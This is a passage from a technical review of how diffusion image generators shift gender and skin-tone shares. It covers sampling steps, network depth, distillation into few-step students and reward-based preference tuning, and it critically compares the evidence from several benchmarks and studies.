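Unlike in the small models, step count affected Stable Diffusion 2.1's output even without fresh noise, so numerical error could be the cause in this model. In the lawyer test by Roos and colleagues, which used a deterministic sampler, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. The same trend appeared when they added moderate or larger amounts of noise.

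The rise in the share of men is larger than chance would explain. If the lowest share came from the 5,990 images at 6 steps and the highest from the 673 at 250 steps, the 95% intervals are about 94.3–95.4% and 97.5–99.4%. The higher figure depends on only about nine images of women. The researchers report 98% men at 50 steps, so most of the increase had happened by then, and the data cannot establish that it continued.

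A reward model's scores for the images rose with the step count but soon levelled off. As a possible remedy, Roos and colleagues propose stopping at that point, while the share of men is still rising. Even at 6 steps, however, only about one lawyer in 20 was a woman. They also had no figure for the share of women among lawyers in the training data, so the experiment shows that step count changes the output but cannot show that the generator exaggerates an imbalance in its training data.

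The effect of step count on skew differs between models. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) measured how unevenly a diffusion model generated different classes of image. The network itself had an imbalance of roughly 10–15%, and sampling with 256 steps roughly doubled it. Using 512 steps reduced the imbalance, but 1,024 steps did not reduce it further. The same classes remained too common or too rare at every step count. Fewer steps thus increased the imbalance in this model, whereas in Stable Diffusion they produced slightly more women among lawyers. Researchers therefore have to test each generator with the sampler they plan to use.

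### Exaggeration without guidance

Some generators depart from their training data even without guidance. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) reports that one unconditional generator produced 54% men and 46% women. According to *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, generators in this research learned from balanced collections of faces. If this one did too, its share of men, 4 points above an even split, would be a small new skew, which labelling errors could partly explain.

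*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* found much larger shifts. The researchers trained unconditional generators with two to six encoding blocks on CelebA and used them to generate 10,000 images.

| Encoding blocks | Women in the output | Difference from the training data (58.32%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% | +1.35 points |
| 2, larger network | 59.15% | +0.83 points |
| 3 | 60.82% | +2.50 points |
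| 4 | 62.78% | +4.46 points |
| 5 | 69.64% | +11.32 points |
| 6 | 71.15% | +12.83 points |

With 10,000 images per model, chance in sampling would usually move these shares by less than 1 percentage point. The larger two-block network helps check whether deeper models exaggerate only because they have more parameters. In a similar test on handwritten sixes and nines, a two-block network with almost as many parameters as the six-block one behaved like the small two-block network. Deeper models also exaggerated the share of the more common digit when the training split was 60–40, 70–30, 80–20 or 90–10.

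The proposed explanation compares a generator to a method that classifies an image by its nearest neighbours in the training data. As the features become more abstract, each noisy image draws on a wider set of neighbours, and the majority among them wins more often. The researchers illustrate this by repeatedly averaging a grid of blue and yellow cells over blocks of four. If 70% of the cells are blue and randomly placed, a majority vote in each block, with ties broken at random, turns about 78% of the blocks blue.

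The vote exaggerates the majority by design, so the illustration doesn't show that a diffusion network works this way. The trained models are stronger evidence for the effect of depth than for its proposed cause. Deeper networks might also have fitted the data less well, and a single percentage for each depth doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

A generator can score better on visual diversity while producing a smaller share of images of the rarer gender. On CelebA, as the models deepened from two blocks to six, a standard measure of visual diversity rose from 22.91 to 29.12, while men fell from 40.33% to 28.85% of the output.

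## Distillation into few-step models

Distillation trains a student model to generate images in a few steps, and it can skew the student's output in two ways. The student usually learns to imitate a teacher that runs with guidance, so it picks up any change guidance makes to how often each group appears. It may also fail to reproduce the teacher's rarer images. The likelihood of each problem depends on the distillation method.

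### How the recipes work

In guidance distillation, the student learns to produce in one network call the guided prediction that the teacher computes from two. If the student copied that prediction exactly, it would draw men as often as the guided teacher does, so distillation would preserve the skew from guidance without adding any. Some students accept the guidance scale as an input, which lets a user lower it. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most methods, including its own DMD2, instead fix one scale during training. Users of those students can't reduce the skew by lowering the scale.

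Other methods train the student to get from noise to picture in fewer steps. In progressive distillation, each new student learns to do in one step what the previous one did in two. In consistency distillation, which the latent consistency model (LCM) uses, the student learns to produce the same final picture from every point along one of the teacher's paths, so it can jump from the start to the end. Both methods train the student to make the same picture as the teacher from the same starting noise, so a perfect copy would show each group as often as the teacher does. Errors are most likely where a tiny change in the noise turns a man into a woman. A student that blurs this boundary could shift it either way, so there is no strong reason to expect exaggeration.

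Adversarial distillation adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the student's images from real ones or from the teacher's, while the student learns to fool it. SDXL-Turbo combines this with a signal from the teacher, and SDXL-Lightning combines it with progressive distillation. An ideal discriminator would detect if the student drew too few female surgeons, because a picture of one would then be more likely to be real. In practice, adversarial training is known for losing rare kinds of image. The real images are also a second set of training data. For DMD2, which includes a discriminator, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues used 500,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetics, a part of LAION selected for attractive images. The people in these pictures may differ from those in the teacher's data.

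Distribution matching, the main part of DMD2, trains the student to match the teacher's overall distribution of images, not to produce a particular image from each noise input. The student generates an image, the training program adds noise to it, and two networks estimate the score of the noisy image. One network is the frozen teacher, and the other is continually trained on the student's own images so that it estimates the student's score. The training program uses the difference between the two scores to adjust the images the student generates.

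In theory, the teacher should supply its ordinary prompted score here. In practice, developers use the guided score because the results are much better. In *Decoupled DMD* (2025), researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong show what this substitution does. If *s*(*x* | *y*) and *s*(*x*) are the teacher's scores with and without the prompt, and *s*ₛ(*x* | *y*) is the student's, the student's images move in the direction

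[*s*(*x* | *y*) − *s*ₛ(*x* | *y*)] + (*w* − 1) [*s*(*x* | *y*) − *s*(*x*)].

The left-hand bracket is the matching term, which becomes zero once the student matches the unguided teacher. The rest is the guidance term, which remains even then. Training can settle only where the two terms cancel, which is where the student's score equals the teacher's guided score.

The researchers then trained students with each term alone. The guidance term quickly turned the teacher into a few-step generator whose pictures were much like those from the full recipe, but the colours became oversaturated and training eventually collapsed. The matching term gave clearly worse pictures. Leaving guidance out of this recipe to protect the rarer gender would thus reduce quality considerably.

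The guidance term's effect also depends on the noise level at which it acts. On very noisy images, it mainly strengthened broad areas of colour and the overall composition. At that stage, the picture can still become one of either a man or a woman. The improved schedule in *Decoupled DMD* restricts the guidance term in later steps but still applies it at every noise level in the first step.

Yin, Gharbi and colleagues tested DMD2 without distribution matching, the part that carries guidance. They kept the adversarial part, which has no natural way to include guidance. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, fell from 19.32 to 13.77, meaning the output was closer to real images. The score for matching the prompt also fell, from 0.332 to 0.307, meaning the output followed the prompt less closely.

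Distribution matching can lose rare images even without guidance, because it minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the opening section. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this version penalises the student for drawing images that are unlikely under the teacher, but not for never drawing something the teacher draws. If the teacher draws 70% men, a student that draws only men gets a penalty of log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, whereas the usual version would give an infinite penalty. An exact match still scores best, so the objective allows exaggeration but does not encourage it.

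### How far students drift from their teachers

*DefaultShift*, by Yin, Xu and colleagues, is the broadest test so far. It covers 14 pairs of a slow generator and its fast replacement, most of them a teacher and its student. It mainly measures the colours of 48 everyday objects when the prompt names no colour. A colour shift of 0.30 means that, after correcting for chance, about 30% of the student's images would need a different colour to match the teacher's mix of colours.

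The shifts ranged from 0.054 for LCM to 0.303 for the four-step version of NitroFusion. The table gives five pairs, and its cross-fitted column uses the estimator that better avoids false positives.

| Student | Colour shift (95% interval) | Cross-fitted shift | Change in warm colours | Change in grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.254 (0.215–0.293) | 0.228 | +8.2 points | −6.9 points |
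| DMD2 | 0.235 (0.196–0.273) | 0.209 | +15.9 points | −12.4 points |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.203 (0.169–0.239) | 0.181 | −7.0 points | +1.9 points |
| SDXL-Lightning | 0.060 (0.044–0.077) | 0.049 | +4.8 points | −3.8 points |
| LCM | 0.054 (0.040–0.069) | 0.044 | +4.6 points | −4.4 points |

FLUX.1-schnell, the only one of the five students not distilled from SDXL, shifted colours in the opposite direction from the other four. The shifts also depend on what the prompt leaves open. Naming a colour in the prompt reduced the shift by 74–90% in the five students tested this way.

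NitroFusion was distilled from DMD2, which was itself distilled from SDXL. In a smaller test, the shift was 0.249 from SDXL to DMD2 and 0.163 from DMD2 to NitroFusion, but only 0.269 from SDXL to NitroFusion. Shifts from successive rounds of distillation therefore don't simply add up, and it's impossible to tell which round caused which changes by comparing only the first and last models.

To see whether guidance explains the shifts, the researchers raised the teacher's guidance scale and recorded which colours became more or less common. They compared this pattern with each student's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. DMD2 scored 0.923, LCM 0.670, Lightning 0.575 and Turbo 0.269. DMD2's colours were most like those of the teacher, SDXL, at a guidance scale of about 15, although the main comparison ran the teacher at 5.

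This does not show up in ordinary quality scores. In tests by Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, four-step DMD2 had an FID of 19.32 and a prompt-matching score of 0.332, almost identical to those of its teacher, SDXL, at a moderate guidance scale of 6 (19.36 and 0.332).

The match at 15 fits the algebra of distribution matching, but it is a correlation in the colours of objects. *DefaultShift* found some further support by running DMD2 at a guidance weight of 0.5 instead of 1. This reduced the student's uncorrected distance from the teacher from 0.442 to 0.384, though the images also matched their prompts less well. If guidance accounts for most of DMD2's shift, comparing the student with SDXL at 5 combines the effect of stronger guidance with any failure to imitate the teacher.

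Guidance does not explain Turbo's shift, since changing SDXL's guidance scale from 3 to 9 left the distance between SDXL and Turbo at 0.285 or more. Running Turbo for one, two or four steps also made little difference (0.313, 0.297 and 0.309), so the shift comes from its weights rather than the number of steps at generation time. Turbo still concentrated its output, raising the share of the most common colour by 19.4 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for DMD2.

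### Gender and skin tone in pictures of occupations

The colours of cars and cups are weak evidence about stereotypes. *DefaultShift* reports a smaller test on people in its appendix, with 32 occupation prompts and 64 images per prompt from each model. A vision-language model labelled perceived gender and skin tone.

| Student | Teacher | Gender-bias amplification (95% interval) | Skin-tone shift (95% interval) |
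|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | SDXL | 0.070 (0.035 to 0.113) | 0.111 (0.072 to 0.152) |
| LCM | SDXL | 0.001 (−0.030 to 0.036) | 0.038 (0.008 to 0.069) |
| SDXL-Lightning | SDXL | 0.001 (−0.031 to 0.039) | 0.016 (−0.008 to 0.040) |
| SD1.5-LCM | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.026 (−0.048 to −0.003) | not reported |

If the gender measure is a difference in shares, like the study's other measures, Turbo's gender skew was on average about 7 percentage points stronger than its teacher's. The paper doesn't give the formula, so it is unclear how the measure would count an occupation that switched from mostly men to mostly women. The skin-tone figure has no direction, so it can't show whether skin tones became lighter or darker.

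The near-zero results for LCM and Lightning don't rule out an increase. Both intervals include increases of nearly 4 points, more than half of Turbo's increase. Human annotators checked the study's labels for colour and background but not for gender or skin tone, so a difference in labelling error between teacher and student could shift these results by a few points. That difference would have to be quite large to account for all of Turbo's 7-point increase.

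The occupation test did not include DMD2, which would have been the most informative student because its colours look most like the product of strong guidance. Turbo is the only student here with a clear increase in gender bias, and guidance explains its colour shift poorly. The evidence therefore shows that a distilled model can exaggerate its teacher's gender skew, but not that guidance built into the weights was the reason.

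### Why two benchmarks reached a harsher verdict

The *BiasIG* benchmark found more bias in all three distilled versions of SDXL than in SDXL itself. On prompts that left sex, race and age open, where a higher score means less bias, SDXL scored 89.32, Turbo 87.81, LCM 86.87 and Lightning 85.76. The researchers conclude that distillation amplifies bias. Half of them had reached the same view earlier in *FAIntbench* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), where SDXL scored 87.6 and the distilled models scored 86.3 to 86.7.

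*BiasIG* found that every student scored worse than its teacher, but it ranks these three students in the opposite order from *DefaultShift*. Turbo came closest to its teacher in *BiasIG* but shifted the most of the three in *DefaultShift*, while Lightning did worst in *BiasIG* and hardly shifted in *DefaultShift*.

Much of the disagreement comes from combining attributes. *FAIntbench* publishes separate scores, shown here for its occupation prompts on a scale of 100.

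| Attribute | SDXL | Lightning | LCM | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 95.3 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Race | 80.2 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| Age | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

The gender scores are almost equal, which agrees with the results for LCM and Lightning in *DefaultShift*. Lightning and LCM lost most on race, and Turbo lost most on age, which *DefaultShift* didn't measure for people.

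The baseline and the metric can explain why Turbo's gender score still looks too good for a model that exaggerates its teacher's skew by 7 points. Both benchmarks compare occupations with US labour statistics, using the rescaled cosine score that never falls below 50%. Suppose men hold 70% of the jobs in some occupation, the teacher draws 80% men and the student draws 87%. The score falls only from 99.4 to 98.4. If men hold 90% of the jobs, the same change raises the score from 99.5 to 100.0. Exaggerating the teacher's skew can therefore raise the score, and over many occupations the gains and losses partly cancel.

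Sample size explains less. *BiasIG* used 8 images per prompt, *DefaultShift* 64 and *FAIntbench* 800. With only eight images, chance makes the measured shares more uneven than the true ones, especially for a generator with varied output. If SDXL's output is more varied than that of its students, small samples would understate this difference. *BiasIG* also reports that using a single image per prompt changed its scores by only 0.97%.

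Labelling is a bigger worry in *FAIntbench*. Its labeller identified gender correctly about 95% of the time but race only 76% of the time, so a 2-point drop in the race score could have come from a change in picture style that caused labelling errors. When people relabelled a sample of images, the scores changed by 6.8% on average, several times the gap between SDXL and its students. That check covered SDXL and one unrelated generator, but none of the three students.

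*FAIntbench* also ran SDXL at a higher guidance scale (7) than *DefaultShift* did (5). The stronger guidance may already have reduced the variety of the teacher's images, which would make its students look better by comparison.

Luo, Deng and colleagues suggest that students become more biased because they learn from a teacher's output, which already contains the biases of the teacher's training data. That explains why a student would be as skewed as its teacher, but not why it would be more skewed. Still, both benchmarks provide reasonable evidence that these students represent race or age less like the real population than SDXL does. In *FAIntbench*, the students also followed instructions about gender, race and age less often, scoring 70 to 73 against 76 for SDXL. Neither result shows that distillation strengthens the particular associations the teacher learned.

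### What lost variety implies

Distilled few-step models tend to make similar pictures from different starting noises. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) generated 100 images per prompt and measured how different each pair looked. For the prompt "Person", the average distance fell from 0.484 in SDXL to 0.347 in a distilled version. Across five prompts, it fell from 0.337 to 0.264.

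A drop in the average distance between a generator's pictures doesn't by itself show that the rarer gender has become rarer. The distance would fall if the share of men rose from 70% to 90%, because the chance that two pictures show different genders would fall from 42% to 18%. But it also falls if poses, clothes and backgrounds become more alike while the share of men stays at 70%. And like entropy, the distance can stay the same when the share of men drops from 70% to 30%.

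For example, Tang and colleagues show lost variety with a prompt for a smiling woman with long dark brown hair and hazel eyes. Faithful images for this prompt cannot vary in gender, but the student can still lose variety in other features.

*DefaultShift* found that the two problems only partly overlapped. Turbo's shift, averaged over colour, background, lighting and viewpoint, was 0.093 for all combinations of object, template and attribute, but 0.026 for those whose labels stayed as evenly spread as the teacher's. Most of the shift therefore occurred where variety had shrunk, but some changes altered which category was most common without reducing variety. Changes in two standard measures of visual variety each explained less than 5% of the differences between objects in colour shift, so neither measure can replace a count of categories.

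A distilled student model that produces less varied images may still be able to draw the rarer ones. Gandikota and Bau trained small add-ons for SDXL that each adjust one attribute, such as age or a smile, and attached them unchanged to its students. The age control worked about as well on the students as on SDXL, so the students could evidently still draw people of different ages, even if they did so less often by default.

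Few-step students lose much of their variety in the first step. In the student that Gandikota and Bau examined, the image's layout was largely settled after one step, while SDXL needed about 30% of its steps. Tang and colleagues tested this on a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. When they used the teacher for the first step and the student for the other three, their diversity score rose from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's own 0.269. This was 91% of the gain available from replacing more steps.

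Because a person's gender also depends on early, coarse structure, the first step is a likely place for distillation to change how often each group appears. The same replacement reduced the colour shifts of DMD2 and Turbo in *DefaultShift*. But the diversity experiments compare general visual features rather than counting demographic groups, so they can't show which groups would appear more often if variety returned. Tang and colleagues found that a four-step student of the video generator Wan2.1 had a diversity score of 0.337, compared with 0.501 for its teacher, but nobody counted the demographic groups in those clips either.

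### The missing comparison with the training data

None of these studies compares a student with the images its teacher was trained on. *DefaultShift* uses the teacher as its baseline, and the two benchmarks use population and workforce statistics. Gandikota and Bau calculate FID against COCO, a set of everyday photographs used in place of the real training set.

Comparing a student model only with its teacher can overstate or understate how much the student amplifies a stereotype in the training data. Suppose men appear in 80% of the training images for an occupation, 70% of the teacher's images and 77% of the student's. The student shows men 7 points more often than the teacher but 3 points less often than the training data. If men appear in only 60% of the training images, the student's amplification is 17 points, 10 of which were already present in the teacher's images.

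To find which stage caused the exaggeration, a researcher therefore needs the share of men in the training images and in the teacher's images with and without guidance. If the student also learned from a discriminator, as DMD2 does, the researcher needs to count the men in the discriminator's real images separately, because those images may have shifted the student towards a different mix of people.

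Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a practical place to start because Seshadri and colleagues have measured the gender split in its training images for 62 occupations, and at least two of its few-step students, SD1.5-LCM and Hyper-SD15, are public. A researcher could run the same prompts through the teacher at *w* = 1 and *w* = 7.5, and through both students. Small generators trained on coloured digits would give a cleaner test of the distillation methods, because the skew in the data is known exactly. A researcher could distil the same teacher by each method, with and without guidance, and see which students produce a digit's usual colour more often than it appears in the training data.

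## Preference tuning and reward optimization

Preference tuning follows human choices, so it can raise or lower a group's share of the generated images regardless of its share of the training images. Preference tuning is now common. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of the 18 open-weight generators on a popular leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had been preference-tuned, three had not, and the documentation was unclear about the other five.

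### From human choices to new pictures

As Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, explain, developers who train a reward model on human choices usually assume that the chance of picking one image over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(*x*₁ beats *x*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*₁) − *r*(*x*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*).

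Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts *r* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. PickScore was trained on the choices of people using a web app, while HPS and ImageReward were trained on annotators' rankings. Developers also use CLIP as a reward model, although it was trained on captioned images rather than human choices.

A developer can use the scores to change the generator's weights. Methods such as DRaFT and AlignProp calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the score and adjust the weights accordingly. Reinforcement learning instead treats each denoising step as an action to reward.

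Diffusion-DPO, which needs no reward model, adds noise to the winner and the loser of each human choice, and both the generator and a frozen copy of the original try to remove it. If *s* is the generator's squared error on an image minus the copy's, the loss is

−log σ(−β[*s*(winner) − *s*(loser)]).

The loss falls when the generator improves more on winning images than on losing ones. Lu and colleagues argue that treating every choice as certain causes over-optimisation, so their version gives less weight to pairs with similar PickScores. They also use PickScore to pick the winner in each pair, so any gender gap in its scores enters the labels.

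Two other uses do not change the generator's weights. A service can generate several images and keep the one with the highest score. It can also optimise the starting noise, as ReNO does. This method generates an image in one step, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and repeats.

### How a small score gap becomes a large difference in shares

Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution. The reference is typically the generator before tuning. *DualHeads* (2026) gives the best possible distribution for a prompt *c*:

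*p*\*(*x* | *c*) = *p*_ref(*x* | *c*) exp(*r*(*x*, *c*)/β) / *Z*(*c*),

where *Z*(*c*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the generator close to the reference, and a small one concentrates its output on high-scoring images.

Suppose all images of men get the same score, and all images of women get a score 0.1 lower. At β = 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds of a man by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, which turns an even split into 88% men. If the scores follow the formula for human choices, people would pick the man in only 52.5% of pairs showing one man and one woman. A researcher would need about 3,100 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this preference.

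The table gives the share of men after ideal tuning with the same gap of 0.1.

| β | 50% men before, men score higher | 70% men before, men score higher | 70% men before, women score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 74.0% | 65.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 1.5% |

The same tuning method can therefore enlarge a skew, shrink it or reverse it, depending on which group scores higher for that prompt.

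As with guidance, tuning can change the groups' shares even when their average rewards are equal. If every image of a woman scores 0.5, while half the images of men score 0.6 and half score 0.4, both groups average 0.5. But at β = 0.05, tuning turns an even split into 79% men. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) treats guidance and reward tuning as members of the same family. The formula above gives the target distribution of guidance when the reference is the model at *w* = 1, the reward is log *p*(*y* | *x*) and β = 1/(*w* − 1). A guidance scale of 7.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.15.

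Values of β are hard to compare between studies. Reward models use different scales. PickScore values are often near 20 and HPSv2.1 values near 0.3, so a gap of 0.1 means much more in HPSv2.1. In Diffusion-DPO, β multiplies differences in denoising error, and *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) set it to 1,000 when tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5.

In practice, tuning can also miss the ideal distribution. Its objective, like that of distribution-matching distillation, does not directly penalise the generator for omitting likely images. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, note that aggressive tuning often makes the output collapse onto a few kinds of image. Existing penalties restrain the sampling path and affect the final distribution only indirectly. Their penalty acts directly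 on that distribution and increased diversity by up to 29% at the same peak reward. They measured overall image variety, so the result does not show whether the penalty reduced shifts in demographic shares.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several images involves no β, but generating more candidates has a similar effect to lowering β. If every image of a man outscores every image of a woman, picking the best of four turns an even split into 94% men. If the scores overlap heavily, with images of men averaging half a standard deviation higher, picking the better of two gives only about 57% men.

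### Which people score higher

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used reward models to score sets of images that differ mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. They used regression to estimate how much each attribute changed the score for a given prompt. The models tended to score male faces higher for occupations in which men hold most US jobs, and female faces higher for mostly female occupations. But male faces also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while female faces did not similarly outscore male ones in mostly male occupations.

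*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) objects to audits that compare different images, because lighting, composition and rendering faults vary along with skin tone. When the researchers gradually changed skin tone within a single image, the score fell whether the skin became lighter or darker. Someone comparing the original with only one altered version could mistake this penalty for a preference between groups.

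The objection about lighting and editing faults doesn't explain the occupational pattern. One of the collections that Abdel Magid and colleagues used shows only faces, so the same pictures can be scored against every occupation. If the gender gap changes when only the prompt changes, those faults cannot be the reason. The gaps were smaller in a collection that showed uniforms and workplaces, which suggests that the reward models rely more on gender when the picture has few other clues about the job.

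The objection is more serious for race. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". But in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of HPS on different generated images, and both gave images of White people below-average scores. Because the preference reversed when the test images changed, it may come partly from the images.

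Mannering and colleagues looked for a source of bias in human choices. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs limits the influence of generation faults. Participants tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality". This tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference (*p* = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

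Reward models showed the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 base images. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), whose annotation instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlations for CLIP or for an aesthetic scorer that had not learned from human preference data. The edits may have changed other features too, but HPSv3 scores also rose with attractiveness in two collections of real photographs (0.35 in each).

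### What happened when researchers optimised the starting noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO with three fast generators, SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a distilled version of PixArt-α, and kept the weights fixed. They wanted to test whether optimisation would change a person's apparent race or gender when the prompt named neither. They needed initial images of people from many groups, which these generators rarely produce for prompts such as "photo of a doctor".

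The researchers therefore searched for noise from which "photo of a doctor" would produce, for example, a Black female doctor. For each combination of 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, they made three reference images with another generator, using a prompt that stated race and gender. They then adjusted random noise for 200 iterations with a prompt that named the gender, and for another 200 with a prompt that named neither gender nor race. The search sometimes failed, so they classified each image before and after optimisation.

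ReNO ran for 100 iterations from these starting points. The table shows how many images first classified as non-White were later classified as White, averaged over the generators.

| Reward model | Non-White images reclassified as White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Images that started as White overwhelmingly stayed White. More than 39% of female images became male under ImageReward, and more than 26% did under CLIP. In separate tests, optimisation sexualised women more than men.

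These percentages are not increases in the White share of ordinary output. If a generator drew White people 90% of the time from random noise, and 89.2% of the remaining images became White while no White images changed, the share would rise by 8.9 points to 98.9%. Even this estimate assumes that ordinary noise behaves like the noise the researchers searched for.

That assumption is doubtful. The search had found noise for which the generator drew people it seldom draws by default. Almost any further change to that noise might return the image to the default, which for many occupations is a White person. ReNO also penalizes unusual noise, which could have the same effect. Some of the 89.2% could therefore be drift back to the default that has little to do with what HPS scores highly.

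Reversing the objective provides the best evidence that the direction of the reward matters and that drift is not the full explanation. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the same procedure with the sign of the reward flipped, so that each step lowered the score. They kept the same starting noise and the same penalty on unusual noise. If any movement sent images back to the default, the reversed runs would also have turned most of them White. Instead, Black, Latino and Asian images kept their classifications more often, and with HPS and ImageReward more images from other groups became Black.

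The reversed runs do not show how many images would have become White under a neutral objective. The researchers had a suitable control, Incompression, which scores only the fine detail in an image and involves no training data, but they give no figure for it when they describe the racial and gender changes. If all three reward models moved the noise about equally far, drift alone could explain at most roughly the 36.2% seen with CLIP, which is less than half of the HPS figure.

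The classifier adds some uncertainty because it assigns each image to the group whose real photographs are closest in CLIP's numerical representation, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. Optimising for HPS could therefore change an image's CLIP representation more than its visible appearance. The published examples show visible changes in race and gender, but people did not label the full set.

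Mannering and colleagues avoided the problem of unusual starting points by using ordinary random noise. They optimised 300 faces from PixArt-α with HPSv2.1, using prompts for a face, an attractive face and an unattractive face. Sixty-one faces changed from male to female and three from female to male, so the share of women rose by about 19 percentage points. Drift to the default cannot easily explain this, because ordinary noise already produces the default mix and random movement would change similar numbers in each direction. The classifier labelled every face White before and after optimisation, so this test cannot confirm the racial result.

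The tilt formula also cannot predict either result. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) shows that drawing noise from a suitably tilted distribution gives the same ideal output as tilting the image distribution directly. ReNO instead adjusts each noise sample to raise its reward until it reaches a nearby high score. The final shares depend on where these adjustments end, so they are weak evidence of what training a generator's weights on the same reward would do.

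### What happened when researchers changed the weights

Few studies directly test image generators before and after preference tuning. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a small celebrity-face generator with PickScore. They generated 5,000 images after each of three rounds of training. Predicted attractiveness rose in both models, and the faces became noticeably younger and more often female. For the celebrity generator, they also compared 1,000 images made from the same seeds before and after tuning, and many non-White faces had become White. These faces came from ordinary noise, so drift from rare starting points cannot explain the change. The study doesn't compare shares by occupation, so it shows a general demographic shift, not a stronger link between, say, nurses and women.

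A different reward can shift the output the other way. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with a reward for diverse skin tones, and the tuned model's example images show a wider range than the original's. These are examples rather than counts, but they fit the formula's prediction that the reward determines the direction of the shift.

The most detailed test of changing a model's weights used video generators. Cai and colleagues asked for people of seven stated ethnicities doing 42 activities, such as baking or reading, without specifying gender, and generated ten videos per prompt. Three vision-language models labelled 16 frames from each video. Their gender labels correlated strongly with human labels (0.89) in a check of 400 videos.

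The base generator, VCM-VC2, was distilled from VideoCrafter-2. Cai and colleagues tuned it separately with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. They also trained two reward models on 2.94 million pairs showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity, with labels that always preferred the man for one model and the woman for the other. The table converts the study's gender scores into shares. The score gap is the average score for images of men minus the average for images of women, in standard deviations.

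| Reward used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (VCM-VC2) | – | 90.2% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 95.6% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 97.9% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61.3% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 68.6% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65.4% |

The two purpose-built reward models give strong evidence of cause and effect. They learned from the same images with opposite labels, and the generators tuned with them differ by about 32 points. In every row, the share of men moved in the direction of the score gap.

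A score gap measured in an audit can suggest which way tuning will shift a generator's output, but not how far. HPSv2.1 scored women only slightly higher than men, yet tuning with it reduced the share of men more than tuning with a reward model trained to always prefer women. The researchers measured these gaps on still images from another generator, and the gaps may differ on VCM-VC2's own frames.

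Even the direction of the change can depend on the training method. T2V-Turbo, another tuned version of VideoCrafter-2, used HPSv2.1 and two video reward models. Its share of men was 91.5%, up from 87.9% in VideoCrafter-2, but it was also distilled, so the reward models may not have caused the increase. InstructVideo, tuned with HPSv2.0, raised the share from 74.1% to 76.5%, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

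Tuning also made gender more consistent within each video. All 16 frames had the same gender label in 88.5% of the base generator's videos and 98.3% of videos from the generator tuned with HPSv2.0.

When prompts left ethnicity open, the share of White people appears to have risen from about 89% to 93% after tuning with HPSv2.1, although Cai and colleagues describe the change as an improvement. They report each group's share minus an even share, and this score fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for White people. But the published scores for each generator add up to zero only if the even share is based on the groups that appeared in its videos. That even share is a quarter for the base generator, whose videos showed four groups, and a half for the tuned one, whose videos showed two. Calculated the same way, the White share was about 87% with HPSv2.0 and 88% with PickScore. With 420 videos per generator,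 chance could explain differences of this size.

### Is the skew from the training data or the annotators?

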